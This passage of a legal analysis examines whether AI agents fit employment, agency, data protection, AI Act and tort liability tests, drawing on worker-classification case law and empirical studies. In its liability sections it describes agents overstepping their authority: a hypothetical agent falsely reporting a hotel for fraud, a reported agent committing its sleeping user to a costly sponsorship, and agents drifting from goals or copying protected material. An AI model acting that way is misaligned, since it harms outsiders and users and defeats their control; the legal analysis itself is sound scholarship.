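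| Skims every application and departs from the agent's view in 5 cases | Probably a decision | Unclear whether skimming is enough review | High-risk |
| Nothing, because the agent sends the rejections itself | A decision | An automated decision | High-risk |

The result in the AI Act column never changes because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The exemptions in Article 6(3) don't apply, since rating applicants from their personal data is profiling. If the manager had told the agent only to file applications by vacancy and flag missing documents, it could have qualified for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR among the other rules that a recruitment agent triggers.

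The middle row extends the SCHUFA judgment somewhat beyond its facts. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the Court wanted to make sure one of them could explain the score. The Hamburg company both runs the agent and rejects the applicants, so it cannot say somebody else decided. A court could therefore limit the judgment to outside scorers and ask only whether the recruiter's skimming amounts to a real decision of her own. But the company may know as little about how the agent reached a rating of 43 as a bank knows about how a credit score was calculated, which is the problem the Court set out to solve.

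Each test can go wrong on these facts. Under SCHUFA, as under Chang's test, an agent might count as the decision-maker just because its advice is good. In California, the agent can count as an aid if the recruiter meets the formal requirements, even if the recruiter never affects a result. New York City's hiring-tool law also depends on how far a tool replaces human discretion. The AI Act avoids these questions about the recruiter but depends on a list of high-risk uses. An agent that turned down home insurance applications without any human review would not be high-risk under the insurance entry, which covers only life and health insurance.

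Who counts as the provider depends mostly on the vendor's own documents. The European Commission says that if the vendor presents a general-purpose system as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. In that case, the agent was already high-risk before the Hamburg company bought it, and the vendor is its provider. The company remains a deployer unless it puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it.

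If the vendor has clearly excluded recruitment in its terms, instructions and advertising, the agent was not high-risk when the company bought it. The manager has arguably given it a new purpose, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. If the terms exclude recruitment but a promotional video shows the agent sorting CVs, the exclusion fails and the vendor is the provider. The manager's instruction is the same in all three cases, and she may not have seen the material that determines her company's role.

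It is also uncertain whether typing an instruction changes a system's purpose. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the *provider* intends, so strictly speaking a customer can't change it. A customer can only use the system for something else, which the Act covers separately as "reasonably foreseeable misuse". That concept would be largely redundant if every use outside the vendor's stated purpose made the customer a provider. It would be sensible to treat a recruiter who once pastes a CV into the agent as misusing it, and a company that sets up a permanent screening procedure as giving it a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how to distinguish the two.

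If the company does become the provider, it will struggle to meet the Act's requirements, because it would have to document how the system was developed and tested when it only wrote a paragraph of instructions. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless that provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose agent stays out of the high-risk category mainly when its vendor has excluded high-risk uses in much the same terms. The customers most likely to become providers by changing a system's purpose are therefore also the least likely to have a right to the vendor's help.

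## How predictable the outcomes are

A vague test can be workable for a company if its lawyers can still predict how a court will rule. Most of the evidence on whether lawyers can do this comes from disputes about human workers, which American courts have decided with multi-factor tests for decades. Some also comes from trademark cases, where judges use similar tests.

### One driver contract, seven courts

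FedEx Ground's delivery drivers signed a standard Operating Agreement that called them contractors. Drivers sued in about 40 states, claiming that they were employees, according to Proskauer's *Alexander v. FedEx Ground Package Sys., Inc*. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re FedEx Ground Package System, Inc. Employment Practices Litigation* reports that the federal courts sent the cases to one judge, Robert Miller in Indiana, for all pretrial stages in 2005, on FedEx's initiative and over the drivers' strong objections. Nearly all the claims rested on state law.

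Miller decided the Kansas case first, on a record both sides had agreed on, which contained the form agreement and evidence about some of FedEx's working practices. In August 2010 he held that the Kansas drivers were contractors. He then gave the parties in the other class actions five pages each to address their own cases (Miller 2010, *In re FedEx Ground Package System, Inc.*). He ruled on those cases in December, in an opinion that ran to 182 pages and affected 42 cases, according to Courthouse News. Overdrive's *Class-action suit ruling favors FedEx Ground* reports that one of his reasons was that FedEx could cancel a contract for breach or decline to renew it but could not dismiss a driver at will.

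The drivers appealed, and the Seventh Circuit asked the Kansas Supreme Court how Kansas law classified them. In October 2014 the Kansas court answered that they were employees on the same undisputed facts. It held that FedEx had created an employment relationship and "dressed that relationship in independent contractor clothing", as quoted in MH&L's *FedEx Ground Loses Another Court Decision About Driver Classification Practices*. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Court Sides with Kansas Drivers in FedEx Employee Status Case* (2015) reports that the Seventh Circuit adopted that answer in July 2015.

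Other courts had meanwhile considered FedEx drivers. Midpage's *Craig v. FedEx Ground Package System, Inc* (2014) lists two of these earlier decisions, from California in 2007 and the D.C. Circuit in 2009.

| Court | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California Court of Appeal, 2007 | California's multi-factor test, centred on the right to control | Employees |
| D.C. Circuit, 2009 | Common-law agency test, under federal labour relations law | Contractors |
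| Federal trial court in Indiana, 2010 | Right to control, under the Kansas wage statute and then other states' laws | Contractors |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2014 | California and Oregon tests, centred on the right to control | Employees |
| Kansas Supreme Court, October 2014 | Right to control, under the Kansas wage statute | Employees |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2015 | Common-law factors, under Florida law | Left to a jury |
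| Seventh Circuit, 2015 | The Kansas Supreme Court's answer | Employees |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the laws. The D.C. Circuit was deciding whether drivers had rights under the labour relations statute, while most of the other courts were dealing with claims about pay and expenses. The two Kansas rulings are a better comparison, because Judge Miller and the Kansas Supreme Court applied the same statute to the same agreed facts and disagreed about what those facts amounted to. Miller gave weight to the limits on FedEx's power to dismiss drivers, whereas the Kansas justices saw "control and micromanaging" that undermined the independence the drivers had on paper. The Eleventh Circuit thought that reasonable jurors could reach either conclusion.

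The state-law rulings eventually became consistent enough that, by the end of 2015, a lawyer could have told a parcel company with the same contract that it would probably lose. That was ten years after the cases went to Miller, and FedEx had already said that the Kansas decision concerned an old practice (Insurance Journal, *Kansas Court Ruling on Drivers Applies to Old Practice, FedEx Says*, 2014).

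### Two deadlocked juries

Different laws cannot explain the jurors' disagreement in *Razak v. Uber*, because the jurors in each trial heard the same evidence and instructions. Three Philadelphia drivers for UberBLACK, Uber's luxury car service, sued in 2016. Judge Michael Baylson first ruled for Uber without a trial, but in 2020 the Third Circuit sent the case back because too many facts were in dispute, including facts about control. According to BIICL's *Razak v Uber Technologies Inc*, which summarises the ruling, Uber set the drivers' pay and told them where to drop passengers but had no right to decide when they drove.

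In *Razak et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, the first jury deadlocked in 2024. Each side then asked the judge, Baylson, to rule in its favor as a matter of law. On 4 June he refused both requests and scheduled a second trial for the following week (Baylson, 2024). The second jury also deadlocked. On 30 July he gave judgment to Uber as a matter of law, according to Hunton's *Uber's Rocky Journey Through Pa. Trials Highlights Risks and Strategies*. A judge may do that only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence, but eight weeks earlier Baylson had thought the question fit for a jury.

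The drivers appealed, but at the hearing in September 2025 the Third Circuit appeared unwilling to allow a third trial (Bloomberg Law, *Third Circuit Struggles With Reviving Uber Classification Case*, 2025). Both sides agreed to drop the appeal on 28 April 2026 (Morse, *Uber, Drivers Drop Appeal In Yearslong Misclassification Fight*, 2026). After ten years the drivers had lost, but no appeals court had ruled on whether they were contractors.

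In two trials of a case with only three plaintiffs, neither side could persuade a whole jury. The jurors may not have been evenly split, though, because a single juror can produce a deadlock.

### One driver, two tests

Raef Lawson briefly delivered food for Grubhub in Los Angeles in 2015 and 2016, and sued for minimum wages, overtime and expenses. After a trial, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley held in February 2018 that he was a contractor under *Borello*, California's older multi-factor test. Two months later the California Supreme Court adopted the ABC test in *Dynamex*, and it later held that the new test also applied to earlier conduct. The Ninth Circuit therefore set aside Grubhub's victory in 2021 (Kaufman and Hasan, *Ninth Circuit Reversed Grubhub's Victory on Independent Contractor Classification*).

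In March 2023 Corley held that Lawson was an employee. According to Reminger, Grubhub could not prove condition B, that his work was outside the usual course of its business, because it needs drivers to deliver the food. Bloomberg's *Ex-Grubhub Driver Wins $65 in 8-Year-Fight to Be Called Employee* (2023) reports that Corley awarded him $65.11 for minimum-wage violations and nothing for overtime, since he had never worked more than 40 hours in a week. In a 2022 order, available through Docket Alarm, she had ruled that *Borello*, the test under which he had been a contractor, still governed his claim for expenses. So the same deliveries fell under different tests depending on whether he claimed wages or the cost of running his car.

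The small award had larger consequences. By October 2025, delivery drivers were seeking approval of a $24.8 million class settlement, discussed in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025).

Lawson's case was unpredictable for a different reason than Razak's. Neither side could have known in 2015 which test Corley would use. Once she knew that the ABC test applied and that no exemption did, the answer was fairly obvious.

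### What judges do with long lists

Individual cases can mislead, because lawyers write about the unusual ones. Beebe's *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006) instead collected the 331 reported federal trial-court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that made substantial use of a factor test to decide whether consumers were likely to confuse two brands. These tests have the same form as the totality tests for workers, though they don't concern anyone's role. The appeals courts' lists range from six to thirteen factors, and judges regularly repeat that no single factor is decisive.

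On average, the judges left out fewer than one in ten of the factors on their local list, and only six opinions added a factor that was not on it. But most of the factors made little difference to the result. Beebe studied 192 opinions in which a judge had decided on a preliminary injunction or held a trial without a jury. If he knew only whether the judge had found the two brands similar, he could classify 173 of the outcomes correctly, or 90%. Adding the closeness of the two companies' goods raised this to 96%. A sequence of five questions reached 97%, and it took 2.22 answers on average to classify a case.

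The defendant won in all 71 opinions in this sample where similarity did not favour confusion, and the plaintiff won in all 65 where the judge found both similar brands and an intent to confuse customers. In terms of the weighted sum, the other factors together could not make up for a lack of similarity, which contradicts the judges' own description of the test. Beebe also thinks judges often choose a result from the core factors and then make their findings on the other factors match it, which he calls "stampeding".

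These percentages do not mean that a lawyer could have predicted 97% of the cases. Beebe tested his sequence of questions on the same opinions he used to build it. More importantly, his inputs are the judges' own findings, whereas a lawyer advising a client before trial has to guess whether the judge will call the two brand names similar. If judges adjust some findings to suit a result they have already reached, that also partly explains why those findings match the result.

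Results also varied by circuit, with plaintiffs winning the test in 64% of the opinions from the Ninth Circuit's trial courts and 37% of those from the Second Circuit's. Beebe suspects that the circuits' different tests cause the gap, but he cautions that such rates are hard to interpret because plaintiffs may bring weaker cases in some places. *Trademark Confusion Revealed* (2022) found that courts in more recent opinions still analyse only a handful of factors or combine several.

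Charlotte Alexander, who taught legal studies at Georgia State University, coded 154 federal rulings from 2005 to 2014 with two law students for *Misclassification and Antidiscrimination* (2017). In each ruling, a worker suing under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, argued that she was really an employee. About 66% of the workers lost, a high rate given that Alexander counted any ruling that let the case continue as a win for the worker.

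Most courts used the common-law test, and others used a hybrid that also considers economic dependence. Lawyers generally expect the hybrid to favour workers, but Alexander found that the choice between them had no statistically significant effect. In 14 cases the judge named no test at all, and the worker lost every time. Other things did predict the outcome:

- A worker with a specialist lawyer had an estimated 47% chance of winning, against 10% for one without any lawyer.
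- If the judge mentioned a written contract between the parties, the chance fell by about 26 percentage points.
- Workers did better in the First, Second, Fourth and D.C. Circuits than in the Fifth.

The result for contracts is awkward for the courts, which often say that a label cannot settle status. Still, Alexander's figures are imprecise, because her model has 37 variables for 154 cases. The true advantage of having a specialist lawyer could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 58 percentage points. That advantage may also have little to do with skill, because good lawyers can refuse weak cases and Alexander had no direct measure of how strong each worker's claim was.

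She later studied a larger sample with Mohammad Javad Feizollahi, using software to analyse the text of 747 federal rulings on whether a worker was an employee. According to the summary of their paper, *Decisional Shortcuts and Selection Effects* (2020), judges found the worker to be a contractor in 38% of the rulings, and the worker's occupation strongly predicted the outcome. They suggest that judges who lack a usable definition of "employee" rely on occupation instead. Workers' lawyers notice which occupations win and bring more of those cases, which gives judges still more precedents about the same occupations.

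### Predicting by machine

If judges rely on a few facts, a computer should be able to learn which ones. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues built a system that looks for patterns in past tax judgments, including judgments on worker status, and gives a percentage confidence for each prediction. His company Blue J reports that its model for US worker classification agrees with the courts 97% of the time. *Determining Worker Type from Legal Text Data Using Machine Learning* describes a neural network that distinguished employees from contractors with 91.5% accuracy, using cases labelled by law researchers. *The use of AI in legal systems* (2023) applies a similar approach to cases from the United States and Canada.

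These figures are high for a question on which Judge Miller and the Kansas Supreme Court disagreed. But Blue J's 97% covers its whole database of decisions. If the model learned from those decisions, it will do worse on new ones. The limit on Beebe's result also applies here, because somebody has to enter the facts first. When researchers take the facts from a published judgment, they get the judge's version, which leaves out whatever the judge thought unimportant and describes the rest in words that fit the conclusion.

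### Easterbrook's objection and the replies

Judge Frank Easterbrook compared the factors to a kaleidoscope in *Lauritzen*, a 1987 case about pickle pickers. He agreed with his colleagues that the pickers were employees but disagreed with their reasoning. He argued that people are entitled to know the rule before they act, and that a test is a poor one if nobody knows where he stands until a lawsuit is over. He thought that when the same pattern of facts keeps coming back, courts should be able to say once what follows from it. He allowed for exceptions, such as a subject with which courts have little experience. In a 1990 reinsurance case that Beebe quotes, he complained about an approach that has a trial judge "slice and dice to taste".

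Beebe's figures suggest that Easterbrook was only partly right about what judges do. The trademark judges mostly relied on the same few factors, but wrote as if they had relied on many. Outcomes are therefore more predictable than Easterbrook feared, but the written reasons are a poor guide to them, since a company that improves its position on six minor factors may gain nothing.

Defenders of factor tests usually argue that judgments are a biased sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that when both sides can see who will win, they settle, so only close cases go to trial and plaintiffs should win about half of them. Suppose 1,000 companies use delivery drivers and the law is clear for 950. If the other 50 go to judgment and the drivers win 25 times, anyone who reads only the judgments will think the outcomes are random, even though a competent lawyer could have advised 95%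 of the companies correctly. The win rates in Beebe's injunction and trial opinions fit Priest and Klein's prediction, but Alexander's do not, which may mean that employers settle the cases they expect to lose.

But an arrangement that never reaches a court may still be unclear. Hairdressers and maids are among the workers companies most often misclassify, yet neither appears in Alexander's 154 cases, while doctors and surgeons appear most often. Her earlier research suggests that low-paid workers mostly stay silent or leave. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, argues that uncertain tests, the difficulty of suing and workers' weak bargaining position together let employers choose the default status. On that view, the uncertainty favours employers, because the worker has to go to court to resolve it.

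The selection argument also fits badly with the other reply to Easterbrook, that statistical models predict these cases well. If only toss-ups reached judgment, no model could match the judgments 97% of the time. The uncertainty probably arises early, when a judge decides what the facts amount to, and little of it is left once the judge has described them. The FedEx courts disagreed at this stage, about whether the same contract gave the drivers real independence.

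### What carries over to AI systems

For AI systems, outcomes are hardest to predict at the early stage, when a court decides what each fact shows. A court deciding whether a courier controls her own hours can draw on decades of cases about schedules. Courts have no comparable body of decisions on whether an employer controls a vendor's software because it can change the settings. In the Workday case it is unclear which side such settings help, whereas in most worker cases the parties agree which way a fact points and argue about how strongly. European data protection law has the same problem with online platforms, as the split between the CJEU and its Advocate General in *Russmedia* showed.

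Statistical prediction is not much help yet. Alexander and Feizollahi had 747 rulings, while most of the law on whether an AI vendor is its customers' legal agent consists of one trial judge's orders in one lawsuit. A model trained on courier and insurance-agent cases could estimate the probability that a court would find an AI vendor to be an agent, but those cases would not show whether the estimate was accurate.

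Given Beebe's findings, courts will probably come to rely on two or three facts about an AI system, however many factors they list. A company can't know in advance which ones, though obvious candidates are how often a human overrules the system and whether the vendor or the customer chose the criteria. Judges might also use the kind of product as a shortcut, as they seem to use occupation, and treat anything sold as "software" as a tool and anything sold as a "digital worker" as something more. Outcomes would then be easy to predict, but vendors could influence them by choosing what to call their products.

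The selection argument is also weaker here. Parties can settle clear cases out of court because earlier judgments have made them clear. Without such judgments, a vendor and a rejected applicant may both expect to win and go to court over a question that will look easy ten years later. Some AI questions already have clear answers, such as whether software can itself be an employee, but those answers come from fixed rules, not from weighing factors.

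Standard terms could make a vendor's role clear sooner. A vendor that sells the same service to thousands of customers resembles FedEx with its Operating Agreement, and a single ruling on the terms could settle the vendor's role in most of those relationships. Workday is trying to prevent such a ruling by arguing that a court must judge agency job by job. Judge Miller took a similar view of injury claims against FedEx. He doubted that his ruling would stop injured people from suing the company, because those cases would need evidence about the particular driver.

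## Applying the factors to a capable AI system

The Spanish data protection authority gives an example in which an office assistant, a travel agency and an AI agent each arrange the same business trip. To apply all the tests to this example, suppose that the traveller works for an engineering firm with offices in Spain and California, and that a vendor hosts the agent. The agent has the firm's payment credentials. It finds the trip in her calendar at 8 p.m. and works until 2 a.m., taking 400 steps, such as reading a hotel's terms or comparing two fares. Nobody looks at any of these steps before the itinerary arrives in the morning.

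Only persons can hold these roles, so no court would classify the software itself as an employee or a legal agent. The table still applies each factor to the software as if it could hold such a role. Lawyers reason by this kind of analogy, and the AEPD recommends it.

| Test and factor | Office assistant | Travel agency | AI agent | Direction for the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to control: details of the work | Firm can direct each step | Firm names the trip, agency picks the method | Firm can direct each step but sees almost none | Both ways |
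| Right to control: distinct business | None | Its own | None, though the vendor has one | Employee; contractor if the vendor is the candidate |
| Right to control: local custom | Employers direct such work | Specialists work unsupervised | No settled custom | No answer |
| Right to control: skill | General office skills | Trade knowledge | Broad skills that the firm did not supply | Contractor |
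| Right to control: tools and workplace | Firm's | Agency's | Firm's card, vendor's servers, and the software is itself a tool | No answer |
| Right to control: length | Open-ended | One trip or a yearly contract | Open-ended subscription, runs of a few hours | Both ways |
| Right to control: method of pay | Salary | Fee or commission | None; the vendor charges the firm | No answer |
| Right to control: the parties' beliefs | Employment | Service contract | Software has made no agreement | No answer |
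| Right to control: benefits | Holiday and pension | None | None possible | No answer |
| Economic reality: profit or loss | Fixed salary | Depends on its margins | Cannot gain or lose | No answer |
| Economic reality: integration | Support work, outside the firm's production | Same | Same | Contractor |
| ABC: free from control | Firm fails | Firm passes | Depends on the meaning of control | Both ways |
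| ABC: outside the usual business | Firm has an argument | Firm passes | Firm has an argument | Contractor, weakly |
| ABC: independent trade | Firm fails | Firm passes | Firm fails | Employee |
| Legal agency: the four elements | Present | Usually present | Software cannot consent | Not a legal agent |
| GDPR: purpose and essential means | Firm decides | Firm decides, agency is processor | Firm decides in outline, software picks recipients | Firm is controller, vendor probably processor |
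| Automated decisions: human involvement | The assistant | The agency's staff | None before the booking | Automated, if the effect on somebody is significant |
| EU AI Act: intended purpose | Not an AI system | Not an AI system | Arranging travel is not a listed use | Not high-risk |

### Factors that refer to nothing

A human assistant on a fixed salary has no opportunity for profit or loss, which helps a court classify her because she could have been running a business instead. Software cannot gain or lose money under any arrangement, so this factor does not help classify it. Benefits and method of pay have the same defect. The tools factor depends on the worker being separate from the tools, but an AI agent that runs on the vendor's servers and pays with the firm's card is itself something the firm uses. Agency law has a similar gap. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human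 agent, unlike software, agrees to be under the principal's control.

How a court treats factors that have no answer for an AI agent can decide the case. Suppose a test has ten factors of weight 1 and a threshold of 6, and the agent scores a total of 5 on six factors while the other four have no answer. If the judge counts the unanswered factors as zero, the agent falls below the threshold. If she leaves them out and keeps the threshold at 60% of the remaining weight, the agent needs only 3.6 and passes. The case law has no rule for choosing between these methods, because every factor had some answer for a human worker.

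Read literally, the ABC test gives the odd result that every AI agent is an employee, because the firm must prove that the worker has an independent trade and software has none. In a totality test, a factor that doesn't fit software can count for either side, but the ABC test puts the burden of proof on the firm, so the firm loses.

A court can fill the gaps by treating the vendor as the candidate, since the vendor has premises, profits and a trade. But the answers then describe a software company with thousands of customers. That company looks like a contractor whether its product fills in one form or runs the whole travel desk, so the test no longer measures the work.

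The AEPD's advice to imagine the human version therefore suits data protection better than employment law. Data protection law mainly concerns who receives the traveller's passport number and why, and those questions mean the same thing whether a person or an AI agent makes the booking. The employment lists largely concerned the worker's position, such as her income, equipment and other customers, and the agent has no such position.

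### Two readings of control

Control can mean the power to direct work or the activity of directing it, and the two differ more for an AI agent than for a human worker. A firm has more power over the agent than over a human assistant. It can rewrite the agent's instructions in the middle of a task, block its access to the payment card, run ten copies of it at once, or switch it off without notice. Courts applying the common law mostly look for this kind of power.

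The firm uses very little of that power. A manager who spent thirty seconds on each of the 400 steps would need three hours and twenty minutes, which may be longer than it would take her to book the trip herself. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that one agent working at machine speed already exceeds a person's "span of control", meaning how much she can effectively oversee. An agent can also create more agents, which the same person must then keep track of. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring will work when agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale no human worker reaches. More detailed instructions may not solve the problem either, because an agent has to interpret them, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes, and may do so in a way the principal did not expect.

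The Restatement's example of a full-time cook suggests that the power to control the work should prevail, since the cook is an employee even though nobody expects the employer to interfere. But the cook's employer eats the food and will notice if something is wrong. At 1 a.m. the firm can stop the agent but has no way of knowing that it should. If control matters because a person who can direct the work can also prevent the harm, a power that nobody could use in time deserves less weight than the example implies. No court seems to have decided this for an AI agent.

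The firm also shares its power with the vendor, which can update the software or add hidden instructions. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) would respond by adapting agency law instead of abandoning it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises a more direct answer from Anat Lior, who looks for the principal by asking who was involved, who had supervisory power and who could directly control the agent's actions. She accepts that this can produce several principals, such as a developer and a deployer, and would hold them strictly liable, without proof of fault.

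A court may learn more from how a firm configured its AI agent than from either meaning of control. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) lists the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that a company gave its agent as practical evidence of authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point using Indian law. In *State Bank of India v. Shyama Devi* (1978), the Supreme Court of India found that an employee's fraud fell outside the course of his employment. For an AI agent, the corresponding question would be whether the act was within its configured scope.

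This works well when the settings agree. But suppose the manager typed "book somewhere modest" and left the card's limit at €5,000, and the agent books a suite for €4,000. The agent seems to have exceeded its authority under her instruction but not under its credentials, and a human assistant would have known which to follow.

### One fact, opposite duties

Working unsupervised makes a person look like a contractor, which reduces the hirer's liability for her. Under the rules on automated decisions, however, the absence of a human adds duties to explain a decision and let the person affected contest it.

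Choosing a hotel will rarely count as such a decision. The AEPD repeats the European guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, which says the decision must be able to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact on them, or in extreme cases exclude or discriminate against them. In the AEPD's example, an agent that picks events for employees based on their declared interests does not make such a decision. The case would be much closer if the firm also let the agent manage the travel budget, and the agent refused a trainee the trip she needed for a professional qualification.

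Security rules add a burden even for an ordinary booking. The AEPD describes a "Rule of 2", which grew out of a 2021 rule for web browser software. An agent may combine at most two of three features: it handles unchecked input, it can reach sensitive information, and it acts without supervision. The engineering firm's agent has all three, since it reads hotel websites, holds a passport number and a payment card, and buys things. The AEPD says nobody should allow an agent to run with all three. The rule is a cybersecurity minimum, not a statutory test, but a firm that ignored it would struggle to show that it had managed the risks as the GDPR requires.

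Suppose the firm responds by having a manager approve every payment. The agent then satisfies the Rule of 2. If the manager really considers each booking, the firm also has a good argument that no decision is purely automated. But the firm now plainly controls part of the work, so anyone the agent injures has a better case for treating the firm like an employer. The firm remains the controller of the traveller's data either way.

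Tests with different purposes can reasonably treat the same fact differently. A courier, for example, can be an employee for overtime and a contractor for accidents. Different treatment is harder to defend here because data protection law and the control test for injuries to outsiders respond to a similar danger, that of a consequential act no responsible person has looked at. As that danger grows, data protection law adds duties while the control test removes them.

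### Does liability shrink as systems improve?

Suppose that at 1 a.m. the agent tries to recover a deposit and wrongly reports a small hotel to a payment company for fraud. The payment company freezes the hotel's account over a holiday weekend, and the hotel loses €20,000. If the assistant had sent a negligent report in the course of her work, the firm would be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong itself. If the travel agency had sent it, the firm would generally not be liable, because the agency is a contractor. The worry about the AI agent is that it will fall on the agency's side of the line, and more firmly as it improves:

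1. A company is vicariously liable for another's wrong only if it controls how the other works.
2. The more autonomous a system is, the less its deployer controls how it works.
3. More capable systems work more autonomously.
4. So the deployers of the most capable systems carry the least vicarious liability.

Liability is smallest for the most capable systems, where it is most needed if those systems can also do more damage. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe an employer whose hiring agent develops discriminatory patterns on its own. They argue that the employer may lack the control that vicarious liability requires, although it profits from the agent's work, and they call this an "enterprise responsibility gap". They add that American anti-discrimination law applies to the employer by another route. Their *Operational Agency* gives a copyright example,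 in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends and it deploys further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Vicarious liability for copyright infringement depends on a right and ability to supervise, which the user may not have. *Superintelligence and Law* describes the same difficulty in a start-up whose founder gives market research, a prototype and the investor pitch to three unsupervised agents.

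Premise 3 will often be true in practice because firms buy capable agents largely to avoid supervising them, but it is not a technical necessity. A firm can require approval for every purchase however capable the model is, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already have settings for approving particular actions.

Premise 2 is true only if control means actively controlling the agent, because the firm keeps its right to stop, instruct or delete the agent however long the agent can work by itself. The common law counts a right to control even if the hirer never uses it, so the argument fails wherever courts apply that rule in full. The argument still holds where the test also requires a practical ability to supervise, as in copyright. The firm's right to control is the hotel's strongest reply, but it depends on a court counting a power that the firm could not have used in time.

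The instrumentality rule conflicts with premise 1. If software is an instrument of whoever uses it, it can be neither an employee nor an independent contractor, and the question of control never arises. The rule works well for contracts, so the firm is bound by the bookings. It helps the hotel less, because a person who injures somebody with a tool is usually liable only if she was careless or if the law imposes strict liability for that kind of harm. The hotel would have to show that the firm was careless, and the firm would reply that nobody could have foreseen a false fraud report. The system's autonomy would then matter to the argument about foreseeability. California's 2025 statute stops a defendant from pleading autonomy as a defence in itself, but Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that it does not settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's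 design.

Hirers also remain liable for choosing badly. For software, the duty to choose carefully arguably becomes stricter as autonomy grows, because a firm that cannot supervise an agent at night has to check more beforehand. The hotel has a good claim if the firm gave an untested agent a payment card and permission to contact anyone. If the firm tested the agent thoroughly and set sensible limits, the hotel may recover nothing from it, whereas an equally careful employer would still be liable for the assistant.

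Non-delegable duties do not depend on the firm's carelessness in this way, but they cover only certain relationships and activities. The hotel probably could not find one that fits a false report to a payment company. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expanded its analysis of these duties in the final version of its statement on liability for AI harms. The taskforce is an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. It issued the final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

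The Taskforce's draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this phrase was meant to include the user's limited ability to control the output. The statement therefore starts from roughly the situation in premise 2. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the statement still concludes that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special liability regime, and lists contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation among the available claims. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that the issues are harder where the parties have no contract, as is the case between the hotel and the vendor.

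Product liability does not depend on the deployer's control. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its producer strictly liable for defects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that these include defects that arise when the system learns after deployment. A court presumes a defect if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. The directive compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damaged property, so a hotel could not use it to recover lost income.

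These replies narrow the original conclusion. Although deployers of capable systems do not escape liability in general, they may escape liability that requires no proof of their own fault. This matters most to an outsider who suffers financial loss and has no contract with the vendor.

### Proposals for replacing the control test

Yao, a Stanford researcher, keeps control as the main question but applies it to each harmful step instead of to the whole relationship. One of his cases resembles the hotel's. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He could not pay that, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

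Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Collaborative planning.** Either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor, or the AI advises and the person acts, which he compares to a professional relying on a consultant.
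- **Autonomous drift.** The agent replaces the person's goal with another. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a substantial departure from her duties that ends the employer's liability, and would make the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

To classify a step, a court would read the agent's log and ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or actions connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. The fraud report is connected to the user's goal, since the agent was trying to recover a deposit for a trip it had to arrange, so it counts as collaborative planning even though it was wrong. Because the agent chose the means and nobody confirmed an act that harmed an outsider, Yao would place liability on the developer or deployer that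 left the agent free to do this. The user would share liability only in cases such as knowingly giving the agent blanket authority.

Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, published by the European think tank interface, classify the whole system instead. Their five levels depend on how broad the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools. They borrow from British law on self-driving cars, under which a person in the driving seat is not responsible for driving offences while the car drives itself. Users would be liable for agents at levels 1 to 3, and liability would move towards developers at levels 4 and 5, although the brief's executive summary has the move begin at level 3. An agent that starts by itself, works on the open web and pays without approval probably belongs at level 5, so the hotel's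 claim would be mainly against the companies that built it.

Both proposals accept that the user's liability shrinks and give the hotel somebody else to sue. The engineering firm is hard for both to place, because it uses the agent and also decided to let it run all night with a card. Under Yao's scheme, it can be free of liability as a user and liable as a deployer for the same event. Soder and colleagues warn that users may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if less control always means less liability, and they want neither side to be fully "off the hook". They also point out that Britain requires self-driving cars to be authorised before they go on the road, while no authority approves AI agents in a comparable way. The comparison with the driver is therefore weakest where the user has had to judge the agent's safety herself.

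Yao's analogies also support his argument less than he suggests. When a hirer is not liable for a contractor, the victim can sue the contractor. Here there is no contractor, and Yao puts the developer or deployer in that place because it equipped the agent and failed to constrain it. That policy is sensible, but it does not follow from the control test. The comparison with a frolic has a similar flaw. Under the Restatement (Second) of Agency, quoted in *How to Count AIs* (2026), conduct can fall outside the scope of employment if it is "too little actuated by a purpose to serve the master". An employee on a frolic has a purpose of her own, such as visiting a friend. A program that drifts probably has no purpose of its own, so a court would have to invent a new criterion for when it has drifted too far.

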